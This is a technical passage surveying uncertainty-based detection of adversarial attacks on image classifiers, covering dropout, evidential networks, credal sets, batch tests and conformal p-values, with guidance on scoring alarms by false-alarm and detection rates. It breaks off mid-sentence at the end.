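H(p̄) is the *predictive entropy*. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual versions leaves the part that comes from disagreement between them. The table applies the formula to two models and two labels. It also gives a common substitute for mutual information, the softmax variance, which is the variance of each label's probability across the models, averaged over the labels.

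| Outputs of the two models | Predictive entropy | Average entropy of each model | Mutual information | Softmax variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.16 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.01, 0.99) and (0.01, 0.99) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two rows the average output is (0.5, 0.5), so predictive entropy is the same for both. Mutual information is 0.368 when the two models confidently predict different labels, and zero when each model gives both labels a probability of 0.5. The last row could come from an attack that fully succeeded on both models. Both assign high probability to the same wrong label, so every measure is close to zero.

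Smith and Gal show that softmax variance is, up to a constant factor, the leading term in a series expansion of mutual information. In the first row, the variances of the two labels add up to 0.32, fairly close to the mutual information of 0.368. This would explain why earlier detectors based on variance worked as well as they did.

*Monte Carlo dropout* is the least computationally demanding way to get several versions of a model. Dropout sets randomly chosen units in a network to zero during training. Developers normally switch it off afterwards, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs each image through the network many times, typically 20 to 100, with different units set to zero each time. It needs no further training if the network already has dropout layers. If dropout affects only the last layers, the system can run the computationally heavy early layers once and repeat only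 the last ones.

A *deep ensemble* instead consists of several networks trained from different random starting weights, which multiplies both the training time and the time per image. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) reports that training on CIFAR-10 took 427 minutes for a deep ensemble and 85 minutes for a single network.

### The case for mutual information

Smith and Gal hypothesize that attacked images lie away from the natural images a model was trained on. Different versions of the model should disagree there because no training data constrains them. Predictive entropy should also rise, but it rises for ambiguous natural images too, so an alarm based on it would flag those images as well.

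They tested this on 3,000 images halfway between MNIST digits of different classes, made in two ways. The first was to average the pixels, which gives two overlapping digits unlike anything in the training data. The second was to average the digits' codes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. This gives a single digit that could belong to either class. Entropy was high for both kinds of image, but mutual information was high for the overlapping digits and low for the ambiguous ones.

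Smith and Gal's main test used photographs of cats and dogs. They took a ResNet pretrained on ImageNet, replaced its last layer with a dropout layer and a new output layer, and ran each image through 20 times. Besides FGSM, they used the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without the random start, and the momentum iterative method (MIM), which also averages the gradients of past steps. The budgets were 5 and 10 in the maximum norm, presumably out of 255. The attacker had the classifier's gradients but did not target the uncertainty measures. Smith and Gal do not say how many images they attacked.

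The unattacked images included some with random noise added, so a detector could not score well by flagging any noise. The table gives each measure's AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image gets a higher value than a randomly chosen unattacked one (0.5 is chance). The last column gives the share of attacks that changed the label with dropout on.

| Attack and budget | Entropy, dropout off | Predictive entropy, dropout on | Mutual information | Attacks that succeeded |
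|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 5 | 0.439 | 0.426 | 0.557 | 56.3% |
| FGSM, 10 | 0.502 | 0.480 | 0.529 | 54.7% |
| BIM, 5 | 0.322 | 0.071 | 0.728 | 90.0% |
| BIM, 10 | 0.302 | 0.069 | 0.708 | 91.7% |
| MIM, 5 | 0.347 | 0.048 | 0.657 | 91.7% |
| MIM, 10 | 0.350 | 0.053 | 0.661 | 90.7% |

Mutual information is the only measure that beats chance in every row, but even its best score, 0.728, would make it a weak detector. It barely detects FGSM, scoring 0.497 and 0.491 when Smith and Gal counted only the FGSM images that had changed the label.

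Entropy did worse than chance almost everywhere because attacked images usually had lower entropy than unattacked ones. The iterative attacks had made the model more confident, as in the three-class example at 8 units. Because there are only two classes here, the column with dropout off also shows how maximum softmax probability would have performed.

With dropout on, entropy scored so far below chance against BIM and MIM that an alarm for unusually low entropy would have scored 0.93 to 0.95, far better than mutual information. But such an alarm would be hard to rely on. It works only if clean images have high entropy, and a classifier that is confident about nearly every clean image would normally give them low entropy. Smith and Gal suggest that many of the photographs were ambiguous to their model, and dropout made their classifier less accurate, which is unusual. An attacker who knew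 of the alarm could also stop the attack before the model became too confident.

Smith and Gal identify a reason why even mutual information can fail. Mutual information is predictive entropy minus a term that is never negative, so it can never exceed predictive entropy. Attacks that raise the probability of one wrong label lower the entropy as a side effect, which also lowers the maximum possible mutual information.

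They also found that dropout misses much of the uncertainty it should capture. They compressed MNIST into a two-dimensional map, turned points on the map back into images and computed the mutual information for each. Mutual information was low near the real digits, as expected. But the map had "holes", regions far from any training data where the images were nonsense and the model still classified them confidently. In their example, the network labels a meaningless shape a 2.

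Smith and Gal attribute the holes to dropout sampling only variations around one setting of the weights, when many different settings fit the training data. Combining several dropout networks trained from different starting points removed some of the holes, but they judged this by looking at the map and did not test the ensemble on attacked images. They suggest that attacks exploit these holes. Researchers have also defeated dropout-based detectors with attacks aimed directly at the uncertainty estimate.

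### Dropout in two later classifiers

Later studies still use dropout to flag attacks. Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout*, trained a ResNet-50 on simulated pictures of grenades, landmines, projectiles and rockets. They ran each test image through the network 100 times and measured uncertainty by the variance of the outputs. The attacks, FGSM and PGD, did not target the variance.

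| Image | Variance |
|---|---|
| Clean | 0.222 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.001 | 0.278 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.01 | 0.434 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.05 | 0.555 |
| PGD, ε = 0.02 | 2.454 |
| PGD, ε = 0.03 | 5.614 |

Uncertainty rose with the budget for both attacks, and much more under PGD. But all six values come from one image, and Lekhak and colleagues give no detection rate for the 248-image test set. They also show a noisy training image that the model classified correctly with a variance of 0.839, higher than any FGSM value. A cut-off low enough to catch the FGSM images would have flagged the noisy image as well.

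The variance may not measure uncertainty about the label. Some of the values exceed 0.25, the largest possible variance for any label's probability, so they are probably variances of logits. The network applies dropout just before the layer that computes the logits. If an attack doubled every feature entering that layer, it would roughly double the logits and quadruple the variance that dropout causes, while making the softmax output more confident. The jump under PGD could therefore come from larger logits instead of greater uncertainty.

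Yumlembam, Issac and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures*, tested dropout in a classifier that separates photographs from generated images. They combined predictive entropy and mutual information, both from 20 dropout runs, with three measures of how sensitive the model's weights are to the image. They added the variance of a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows as an image's features differ more from those of the training images. An optimiser chose how much each measure counted and the cut-off above which the system rejects a prediction.

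The attacked images included photographs and images from Stable Diffusion, the generator used in training. The classifier got 99.79% of the 16,000 unattacked images right. Accuracy fell to 44.71% under FGSM and 35.45% under PGD, both with a perturbation budget of 0.01. The attacks used the classifier's loss and did not target the uncertainty measures. The combined measure rejected about 61% of successful attacks, and the Gaussian process alone rejected up to 80%.

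Those rates mean little without the false-alarm rates. On unattacked images from the same source, the combined measure rejected about a third of the correct predictions, while the Gaussian process rejected 3%. The two dropout measures did much worse on their own. At the chosen cut-offs, predictive entropy rejected 74% of correctly classified photographs and 84% of correctly classified generated images, and mutual information rejected 72% and 82%. If the cut-offs were the same in the attack experiments, the Gaussian process did better than the combination on both detection and false alarms, and adding the dropout measures had little practical benefit.

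The attacks were also weaker than they could have been. Accuracy under PGD rose from 35.45% at a budget of 0.01 to 40.57% at 0.05. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so a well-tuned attack should do at least as well with the larger one. The results therefore do not show how the measures would perform against the strongest attacks within these budgets.

### Evidential networks

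An evidential network estimates its uncertainty in a single pass. Instead of softmax outputs, it produces a non-negative amount of evidence e_k for each of the K classes. Adding one to each amount gives the parameters α_k of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. With S as the sum of all the α_k, the predicted probability of class k and the uncertainty u are

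$$p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}.$$

With ten classes and no evidence, S is 10 and u is 1. If one class has 90 units of evidence, S is 100, u falls to 0.1 and the class gets a probability of 0.91. Two classes with 45 units each also give u = 0.1, although each has a probability of 0.46. Like mutual information, u is low for an image that is merely ambiguous. The network needs a special training loss, but once trained, it takes about as much computation to run as an ordinary classifier.

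The measure u is vulnerable to attack because it depends only on the total evidence. Ninety units of evidence for the wrong class give the same u as 90 for the right one, so u does not reveal an attack that produces strong evidence for a wrong label. Some researchers add adversarial training to make such attacks harder.

Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet (2026), in *AEGIS*, report much better detection, but they do not apply the evidential network to the image itself. AEGIS first makes ten altered copies of each image, for example by flipping, blurring or compressing it, and runs them through an ordinary classifier. It then computes five numbers:

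- the share of copies whose label differs from the original's
- the share of copies that disagree with the majority
- the similarity between the image's features and the average of the copies, at an early layer
- the same similarity at a middle layer
- the average entropy of the copies' outputs

A small evidential network uses these five numbers to classify the image as clean or as one of five kinds of attack: FGSM, PGD, patches, geometric changes, or changes to features such as texture. A separate network, trained on examples of all six categories, also screens the image.

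The test used 10,000 clean images from Tiny ImageNet and 10,000 attacked images for each type of attack. The evidential network's output had an average entropy of 0.23 for clean images, 1.12 for FGSM and 1.45 for PGD. The complete system reached AUROCs of 0.961 for FGSM and 0.942 for PGD. Replacing the evidential network with a softmax classifier lowered the overall AUROC from 0.921 to 0.858.

The entropy that rose in AEGIS measures how unsure the detector is about the category of attack, while Smith and Gal measured how unsure a classifier was about the object in the picture. The two results therefore do not conflict, although they look like opposites. The maximum entropy for six categories is 1.79, so at 1.45 the detector could rarely be confident that an image came from PGD. An object classifier could still have been confidently wrong about the same image.

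The attacker had full access to the classifier, but Boughdiri and colleagues describe no attack aimed at the detector and give no perturbation budget. The screening network was trained on FGSM and PGD images, so its high scores on those two attacks are less surprising. The AUROC fell to 0.865 for PGD combined with rotation and scaling, which was not in the training data. Boughdiri and colleagues also write that they trained the evidential network on clean images only, so it is unclear how it could have learned to tell six categories apart.

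### Credal sets

A *credal set* is a set of probability distributions, so each class has a range of probabilities instead of a single value. A wider range means more uncertainty about the class's probability. Manchingal's random-set network produces these ranges by assigning probability mass to groups of classes as well as to single classes. If it assigns 0.5 to {cat}, 0.2 to {dog} and 0.3 to {cat, dog}, the probability of cat is between 0.5, if none of the shared mass belongs to cat, and 0.8, if all of it does. The difference between these bounds, 0.3, is the *credal width*. To get a single probability for each class, the network splits shared mass equally, which gives cat 0.65.

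Ten classes can form more than a thousand groups, so the CIFAR-10 network uses only 20 of them plus the single classes. Training took 113 minutes, compared with 427 for the deep ensemble. The table gives the average credal width of the predicted label, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

| Training data | Width on familiar test images | Unfamiliar test images | Width on unfamiliar test images |
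|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.007 ± 0.044 | SVHN (house numbers) | 0.260 ± 0.322 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.007 ± 0.044 | Intel Image (landscapes and buildings) | 0.587 ± 0.367 |
| MNIST | 0.001 ± 0.013 | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.070 ± 0.167 |
| MNIST | 0.001 ± 0.013 | Kuzushiji-MNIST (Japanese characters) | 0.103 ± 0.200 |
| ImageNet | 0.238 ± 0.266 | ImageNet-O (objects outside its classes) | 0.272 ± 0.275 |

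Average credal width was larger on unfamiliar images in every comparison, and the difference was very large for CIFAR-10. Many individual unfamiliar images can still have a small width, however. For Fashion-MNIST the standard deviation is more than twice the mean, and width can't be negative, so many pictures of clothing probably had a width close to zero. On ImageNet the averages barely differ. ImageNet-O is a hard test because its creators chose images that had been confidently misclassified. With a vision transformer in place of the original network, the gap was somewhat larger, with averages of 0.108 on familiar images and 0.195 on unfamiliar ones.

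None of these images had been attacked. Manchingal ran FGSM and PGD attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but reported the accuracy of the predictions, not their credal width, so the experiments do not show whether the width rises under attack.

Under PGD with ten steps and a budget of 0.03, the random-set network still classified 59.97% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while an ordinary network got none right. But after falling from 93.53% to 60.23% at a budget of 0.005, the random-set network's accuracy stayed almost constant up to 0.05. Manchingal explains that the loss and its gradient are zero for many correct predictions, so the attacks do not affect those predictions.

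But Croce and Hein's results on vanishing gradients showed that a zero gradient does not make an image hard to attack. A fair test of the random-set network would include a gradient-free attack such as Square Attack and record the credal width of every attacked image. The attacks also were not designed to keep the width small.

### How confidence limits each measure

Smith and Gal point out that low entropy forces mutual information down. A similar constraint applies to evidential uncertainty and credal width. In an evidential network, each α_k is at least one, so a label's predicted probability can approach one only if the total evidence is large, which makes u small. In a random-set network, at least half of any mass on a group of two or more labels goes to labels other than the top one, so the credal width is at most twice the total probability of those other labels.

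The table shows what this means for a ten-class model that gives one label a probability of 0.99.

| Measure | Largest possible value | Largest value at 0.99 confidence | Cost beyond an ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minus maximum softmax probability | 0.90 | 0.01 | None |
| Predictive entropy | 2.30 | 0.078 | None for one model; repeated runs if averaged |
| Mutual information | 2.30 | 0.078 | Repeated runs with dropout, or several trained networks |
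| Evidential uncertainty u | 1 | 0.011 | Retraining with a special loss |
| Credal width | 1 | 0.02 | Retraining with outputs for groups of classes |

The limits are the same whether the label is right or wrong. If an attack raises the model's confidence in a wrong label to 0.99, all five measures are close to their minimum, and the image is hard to distinguish from a confidently classified clean one.

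For mutual information, the 0.99 has to be the average over all the sampled models. An attack computed on one network might fool that network but leave the others disagreeing, which would raise mutual information. This is the best reason to use an ensemble despite the extra computation, but none of these studies reports the mutual information or entropy of a deep ensemble under FGSM or PGD. An attacker who knows about the ensemble can also compute the gradient through all its members at once and push them towards the same wrong label.

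### Testing a batch of images

One way around the limit is to look at a network's internal features instead of its output probabilities. Uncertainty-aware Statistical Adversarial Detection, or *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026), uses features from the layer just before the output to compare a window of incoming images with a reference set of clean ones.

USAD first compares how widely the features of the two groups are spread. A kernel function scores the similarity of two feature vectors. The score is one for identical vectors and falls towards zero as they become less similar. A group's spread is one minus the average similarity between its members. If the average similarity is 0.7 for clean images and 0.5 for incoming images, the spreads are 0.3 and 0.5. Zhou and colleagues argue that attacks push images away from natural ones, which can increase or decrease the spread.

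USAD also adds random noise to each image and measures the covariance of the resulting features, which describes how much they vary and which ones vary together. Attacked images often lie close to a decision boundary, so a little noise should change their features differently from those of clean images. USAD then combines the two comparisons into one number.

To decide whether that number is unusually large, USAD pools the clean and incoming images, splits them at random many times and recomputes the number for each split. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, it raises an alarm if the original number is higher than 95% of the recomputed ones. This controls how often a window of clean images triggers an alarm, provided the images come from the same distribution as the reference set.

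USAD needs a window of several images because a single image has no spread. Its result applies to the whole window, so it does not show which images are attacked. But the window can be small. Zhou and colleagues tested windows of 10 to 80 images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. They report that USAD detected attacks almost every time with ten images at 4/255. An older test that compares only average features caught 91% of windows with 100 attacked images, but only 59% with 20.

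Most of the attacks did not take the detector into account, but Zhou and colleagues also tried one designed with knowledge of it and report that USAD remained effective. None of the other studies described here tested an attacker who knew of the uncertainty measure.

In the USAD experiments, the smallest share of attacked images was 20%, or two in a window of ten. An attacker who needs only one success could stay well below that share by sending a single attacked image among many clean ones. USAD also tests whether two groups of images differ, not whether anyone has attacked them, so harmless changes that alter the features, such as a new camera or different weather, could set off the alarm. The method therefore suits a service that receives a steady stream of images better than a system that must accept or reject each image as it arrives.

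## Building an alarm from uncertainty and scoring it

A system that has to accept or reject each image as it arrives can use an uncertainty measure as an alarm by flagging images whose uncertainty exceeds a cut-off. The *detection rate* is the share of attacked images that the alarm flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of clean images that it flags. Lowering the cut-off raises both rates.

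### The procedure

The builder needs three separate groups of held-out images, all of them clean at the start.

1. Freeze the classifier. If the alarm uses set size, choose the nonconformity score and α, and compute the conformal threshold on the first group.
2. Choose a false-alarm rate that the application can tolerate, before looking at any attack results.
3. Compute the uncertainty of every image in the second group. Set the alarm level at the lowest value that keeps the share of flagged images at or below the chosen rate.
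4. Attack the third group and keep the clean originals. Run the alarm on both versions without changing any setting.
5. Report the false-alarm rate on the originals, and the detection rate for each attack at each budget.

Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) set the cut-off this way in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, for a detector that uses a network's internal layers. They give 1% as an example of a suitable false-alarm rate. (Their printed formula takes the highest cut-off that meets the target, but they must mean the lowest, because an infinite cut-off would never raise an alarm and so would always meet it.) The cut-off depends only on clean images, so it isn't tuned to whichever attack the builder happened to try.

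The second group has to be separate from the first because the conformal threshold already fits the first group slightly. The effect is small with a single threshold and thousands of images, but reusing the images breaks the exchangeability that a guarantee on false alarms requires. The third group has to be large because, if the true false-alarm rate is 1%, a test on 1,000 clean images will typically give a figure between 0.4% and 1.6%.

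Comparisons between detectors need a common false-alarm rate. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) retested eight detectors in one software environment but set their false-alarm rates differently: 5% for one detector, 1% or 5% for another depending on the dataset, and 10% for two more. A detector set to 10% can catch more attacks than one set to 5% simply because it flags more images of every kind.

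### What counts as a detection

An attack may fail to change an image in any important way, and the classifier also makes mistakes on clean images. An evaluation should therefore count four groups separately: successful attacks, failed attacks, clean images classified correctly, and clean images classified incorrectly.

| Image | Classifier's label | If the alarm fires | If it stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
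| Clean | Right | False alarm | Correct answer accepted |
| Clean | Wrong | False alarm, but it stops an error | Ordinary error |
| Attacked | Still right | Attack detected, no error to stop | Harmless miss |
| Attacked | Wrong | Attack detected, error stopped | Harmful miss |

A large share of attacks can fail. The CIFAR-10 classifier in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* classified 89.11% of clean images correctly. It still got 14.45% right after FGSM at 8/255, and 46.51% right after a high-confidence Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a small change that gives a wrong label a chosen margin over the others. An alarm that flags 80% of the images the classifier gets wrong after the Carlini-Wagner attack, and 5% of those it still gets right, would flag only 45% of all the attacked images.

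Pooling can also make an alarm look better than it is. In the three-class example with a minimum of 0.2, one unit of attack produces a set of two labels, but the top label is still right. An alarm that fires on sets of two or more would score a success here without preventing a mistake.

The classifier was wrong on 53.5% of images after the high-confidence attack, but it had already been wrong on 10.9% of the clean ones, so some of the errors were there before the attack. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that many papers count an adversarial example only if the classifier had the original right, while some require only that the label changed. An evaluation of prediction sets should also state whether an attack counts as a success when the top label is wrong or only when the true label leaves the set.

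If a flag means that the system gives no answer, the evaluator can score the classifier and the alarm together. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) counts an attacked image as an error only if the classifier answers and gets the label wrong. It counts every abstention on a clean image as an error, so a system can't score well by refusing everything. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018), a proposal for a public contest, prevented this by requiring entrants to reach 80% accuracy on clean images, though they could abstain on every adversarial one. *Playing it Safe* (2019) reports correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers in separate columns, so readers can choose how much weight to give each.

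### Noise of the same size

An alarm may react to any disturbance of the pixels, including harmless ones from a low-quality camera or heavy compression. To test for this, the evaluator adds random noise of the same size as the attack's perturbation to clean images and treats the noisy images as negatives. If the alarm fires as often on these images as on attacked ones, it can't distinguish attacks from random noise.

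*Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017), an early test of dropout uncertainty, used a logistic regression trained on attacked images to combine two measures. One was the variance over 50 dropout runs, and the other estimated how close an image's features lie to those of training images with the same predicted label. With both normal and noisy images as negatives, the combination reached an AUROC of 92.6% on MNIST, and 85% to 93% across several datasets. These results do not show how well uncertainty detects attacks on its own.

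Matching the size of the noise to the attack takes some care. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* describes adding Gaussian noise to each pixel with a scale equal to the norm of the attack's perturbation. This is reasonable for the maximum norm, but for the Euclidean norm, following it literally would add far too much noise, because that norm sums over all the pixels. On a 32-by-32 colour image, the noise would be about 55 times as large as the attack. For FGSM, a simple control matches both norms by moving every colour value by ε, as the attack does, but choosing each direction at random.

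Whether an alarm should fire on noisy images depends on the application. Carlini and colleagues point out that some systems may refuse very noisy images, while others may refuse adversarial images but must still classify noisy ones correctly.

### What whole-number set sizes cost

Set size takes few values, and on an accurate classifier most of the images have the same one. The shares below are invented.

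| Set size | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% |
| 2 | 15% | 25% |
| 3 or more | 5% | 15% |

Flagging every set of two or more labels catches 40% of attacked images with a false-alarm rate of 20%. Flagging only sets of three or more catches 15% with a false-alarm rate of 5%. No cut-off lies between the two, so a builder who can tolerate 10% false alarms has to use the stricter one and misses attacks that an alarm with a 10% false-alarm rate would catch.

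The AUROC follows from the same table. A random attacked image has a larger set than a random clean image with probability 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.95 = 0.3425. The two sizes fall in the same row with probability 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.15 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.525. Counting half of the ties gives 0.3425 + 0.2625 = 0.605. More than half of all comparisons are ties, so much of the AUROC comes from the half credit they receive.

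A randomized rule can reach the rates in between. If the alarm flags all sets of three or more labels and a random third of the sets of two, false alarms come to 10% and detections to 23.3%. But an attacker whose image is flagged may then get it through by submitting it again.

A continuous score avoids the problem. Under THR, a set has at least two labels exactly when the second-highest probability reaches the minimum. An alarm on sets of two or more is therefore an alarm on the second-highest probability, with a cut-off set by conformal calibration to achieve coverage. The builder can instead ignore the set and choose a cut-off on that probability to give 10% false alarms, or any other rate. Keeping the old cut-off gives exactly the same alarm as before.

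A single ranking by set size can't handle empty sets. Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman (2018), in *Cautious Deep Learning*, built conformal sets from an estimate of how typical an image is of each class. They expected attacked images to get either an empty set or one that includes the true label. If they are right, an empty set should raise the alarm, even though zero is the smallest possible size.

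Measured frequencies of each set size under a fixed threshold are hard to find for attacked images, but *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (2026) reports them for astronomical spectra from familiar and unfamiliar kinds of object. With α = 0.10, 89% of familiar spectra and 77.5% of unfamiliar ones got a single label. An alarm on every other size, including zero, would have caught 22.5% of the unfamiliar spectra and falsely flagged 11% of the familiar ones. With α = 0.20, 40% of the unfamiliar spectra got an empty set. The paper calls its method APS but gives the formula for THR, which explains how so many sets could be empty.

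### Conformal p-values for ordinary inputs

Conformal prediction can also control false alarms directly. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, test the hypothesis that a new input comes from the same distribution as a set of clean ones. If the clean calibration images have uncertainties u₁ to uₙ and the new image has uncertainty u, its p-value is

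$$p = \frac{1+\#\{i : u_i \ge u\}}{n+1}.$$

If 30 of 999 calibration images are at least as uncertain as the new image, p is 31/1000 = 0.031. An alarm that fires at p ≤ 0.05 flags the image, but one that fires at p ≤ 0.01 does not. If the new image is exchangeable with the calibration images, the probability that p ≤ 0.05 is at most 5%, by the same ranking argument as for coverage. This holds for entropy, mutual information or any other score, as long as the builder fixed the score without using the calibration images.

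With n calibration images, the p-value can't be smaller than 1/(n+1), so an alarm with a false-alarm target of 0.1% needs at least 999 calibration images before it can flag anything. Ties between scores can keep the false-alarm rate below the target. In the invented example above, sets of three or more labels get a p-value of about 0.05, sets of two get about 0.20, and single-label sets get 1. With a 10% target, the alarm flags only sets of three or more, so its false-alarm rate is about 5%.

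Like coverage, the guaranteed false-alarm rate is an average over calibration sets, so the rate from any one set can be above or below the target. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) demonstrated this variation in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, using more than 530,000 extra images of house numbers. They formed 53 calibration sets of 10,000 images, set each alarm to a target rate of 10%, and measured the false-alarm rate on the remaining images. The rates scattered around 10% as the theory predicts, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. With 999 calibration images and a 5% target, the standard deviation is 0.7 points.

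A builder with only one calibration set may want a stronger guarantee than a false-alarm rate that meets the target on average across calibration sets. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) searches for a stricter cut-off on p that keeps the false-alarm rate within the target with a stated probability. With 999 calibration images, the cut-off drops from 0.050 to 0.041 to give a 90% chance of meeting a 5% target. Bates and colleagues derive a version that holds for all cut-offs at once, and report that stronger guarantees sometimes reduce how many outliers the test finds.

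None of this guarantees any detections. The p-value depends only on how the new image's score ranks against those of clean images, so it has the same AUROC as that score, apart from ties. For example, Smith and Gal's iterative attacks lowered the entropy, so an alarm based on an entropy p-value would have missed most of those images.

### When attacks are rare

Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms if almost every image is clean. Suppose one image in 10,000 is attacked, and the alarm flags 95% of attacked images and 1% of clean ones. In a million images, it flags 95 of the 100 attacked ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 clean ones. Only about 0.9% of the 10,094 flagged images are attacked.

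The result depends heavily on how common attacks are, although the alarm is the same in every row below.

| Share of images attacked | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.0% |
| 1% | 49.0% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% |

If one image in 10,000 is an attack, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one clean image in 10,500, for half of the flags to be real. To show a rate that low with 95% confidence, an evaluator would need to test more than 31,000 clean images without a false alarm, and the CIFAR-10 test set has only 10,000. For a camera that takes 20 frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 1% means one false alarm every five seconds on average. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) warns that too many false positives cause alert fatigue and erode trust in the system.

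Published tests usually resemble the first row of the table. *FeatureLens* (2025) uses 3,000 attacked and 3,000 normal images for each white-box attack, and reports accuracy, F1 score and AUROC. The F1 score combines the detection rate with *precision*, the share of flags that are real. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) sets its cut-off on clean development images for a false-alarm rate of 2%, which is good practice, but computes precision and F1 on a test set that is half attacked. Unlike detection rate, false-alarm rate and AUROC, these two scores and accuracy depend on the mix of attacked and normal images, so they carry over only to a system that faces the same mix.

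One response is to control the share of flags that are false instead of the false-alarm rate. Bates and colleagues prove that the standard Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does this on average with conformal p-values. In a batch of 10,000 images, with a limit of 10% false flags, the procedure would flag a lone attacked image only if its p-value were at most 0.10/10,000, or 0.00001. A p-value that small requires at least 99,999 calibration images, and with exactly that many, the attacked image must be more uncertain than all of them. An alarm based on set size would be unlikely to meet this requirement, since some clean images also have large sets.

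A detector can also collect evidence over several frames. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder for Regression* (Cai, Li and Koutsoukos, 2020) tested this in a driving simulator. A network estimated the distance to a stopped car, and FGSM changed the camera images so that the car appeared far away to the network. The detector reconstructed each frame several times, turned the reconstruction errors into p-values and accumulated the evidence from frame to frame, because relying on a single p-value would have made it oversensitive. It raised no false alarms in 100 normal episodes and detected the attack in all 100 attacked ones, with an average delay of one to nine frames, depending on the settings.

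Zero false alarms in 100 episodes is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3% per episode, and an episode lasts only several seconds. The attack did not target the detector, and it continued from frame to frame once it started. Accumulation across frames helps less against an attacker who needs to change only one frame.

### Conformal Shield

Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Shield*, propose using conformal prediction sets to detect attacks on a classifier of radio signals rather than images. The classifier identifies which of 11 modulation types (ways of encoding information in a radio wave) a signal uses. They reason that an attack that has to stay hidden will raise the probabilities of several wrong classes without letting one dominate, so the sets should grow.

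Ten networks were each trained on nine tenths of the data, and the remaining tenth was used to compute clean calibration scores. A label enters the prediction set if it fits well enough compared with the pooled calibration scores of all ten networks. The score is the negative logarithm of the label's probability, which ranks labels in the same order as THR. The attacks were FGSM, PGD and a version of Carlini-Wagner, with perturbation power between 1% and 100% of the signal's power.

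Average set size rose clearly with attack strength under PGD and Carlini-Wagner, but hardly rose under FGSM or weak perturbations. The rise under PGD is the opposite of the result in the three-class example. Disagreement among the ten networks may explain part of the difference if Wen and colleagues computed the attack on only one of them, but they do not say which network they attacked.

For weak attacks, they add another score, which sums the evidence for each label over all slices of a longer signal. At a perturbation power of 1%, they report a noticeable shift in this score and conclude that the framework can detect attacks. But they give no detection rate, false-alarm rate or AUROC for either measure, and they attacked only the signal types that the classifier recognized well. Clean signals of the harder types would probably have larger sets and cause more false alarms. The results support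 the claim that average set size can rise under attack when the threshold is set on clean data, but they do not show how well an alarm would work, even for radio signals.

### RobustBench and tests of detectors

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the best-known benchmark in this field, ranks classifiers by the share of images they still classify correctly under AutoAttack, but it does not score alarms. It fixes the attack budget at 8/255 in the maximum norm or 0.5 in the Euclidean norm for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and at 4/255 in the maximum norm for ImageNet. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness, but criticizes it for leaving out ordinary models that would serve as baselines.

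RobustBench counts an attack as successful if the model's top label is wrong, regardless of the model's uncertainty. Its rules exclude classifiers with random outputs, which would include those using Monte Carlo dropout, because randomness can make standard attacks fail without making the model more robust. Croce and colleagues also examined the confidence of the submitted models and found that robust models are markedly underconfident. These models give clean images higher entropy, so an alarm threshold set on an ordinary model would produce too many false alarms if applied to them.

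Detector tests have no comparable standard, but they have become more careful. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) runs FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner, AutoAttack and Square Attack, and separates attackers who know about the detector from those who don't. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports AUROC for five attacks on three datasets. It also trains a detector on PGD images alone and tests it on the other four attacks, which shows whether the detector has learned more than PGD's traces.

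Neither the detectors proposed in these works nor the eight in the 2021 comparison use prediction-set size. *Beyond a Single Signal* (Ray, 2026) includes set size among the baselines for a detector of unusual inputs. However, its altered CIFAR-10 images have inverted brightness, blur or a red tint, and no attacker chose these changes to fool the classifier. A standard test of set size against gradient attacks on images, with a clean threshold and a stated false-alarm rate, would fill this gap.

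### Reading a published claim

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports accuracy and AUROC of typically 0.98 to 0.99 on ImageNet, across six attacks. An AUROC does not determine how many attacks a detector catches at a low false-alarm rate. If the scores of clean and attacked images follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.98 catches 72% of attacks at 1% false alarms, and one with 0.99 catches 83%. In the worst case, a detector with an AUROC of 0.98 catches none at that false-alarm rate, because the 2% of clean images with the highest scores could all rank above every attacked one. An accuracy of 0.98 on a test set where half the images are attacked allows a false-alarm rate of up to 4%.

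Before relying on a figure like this, a reader can check the following:

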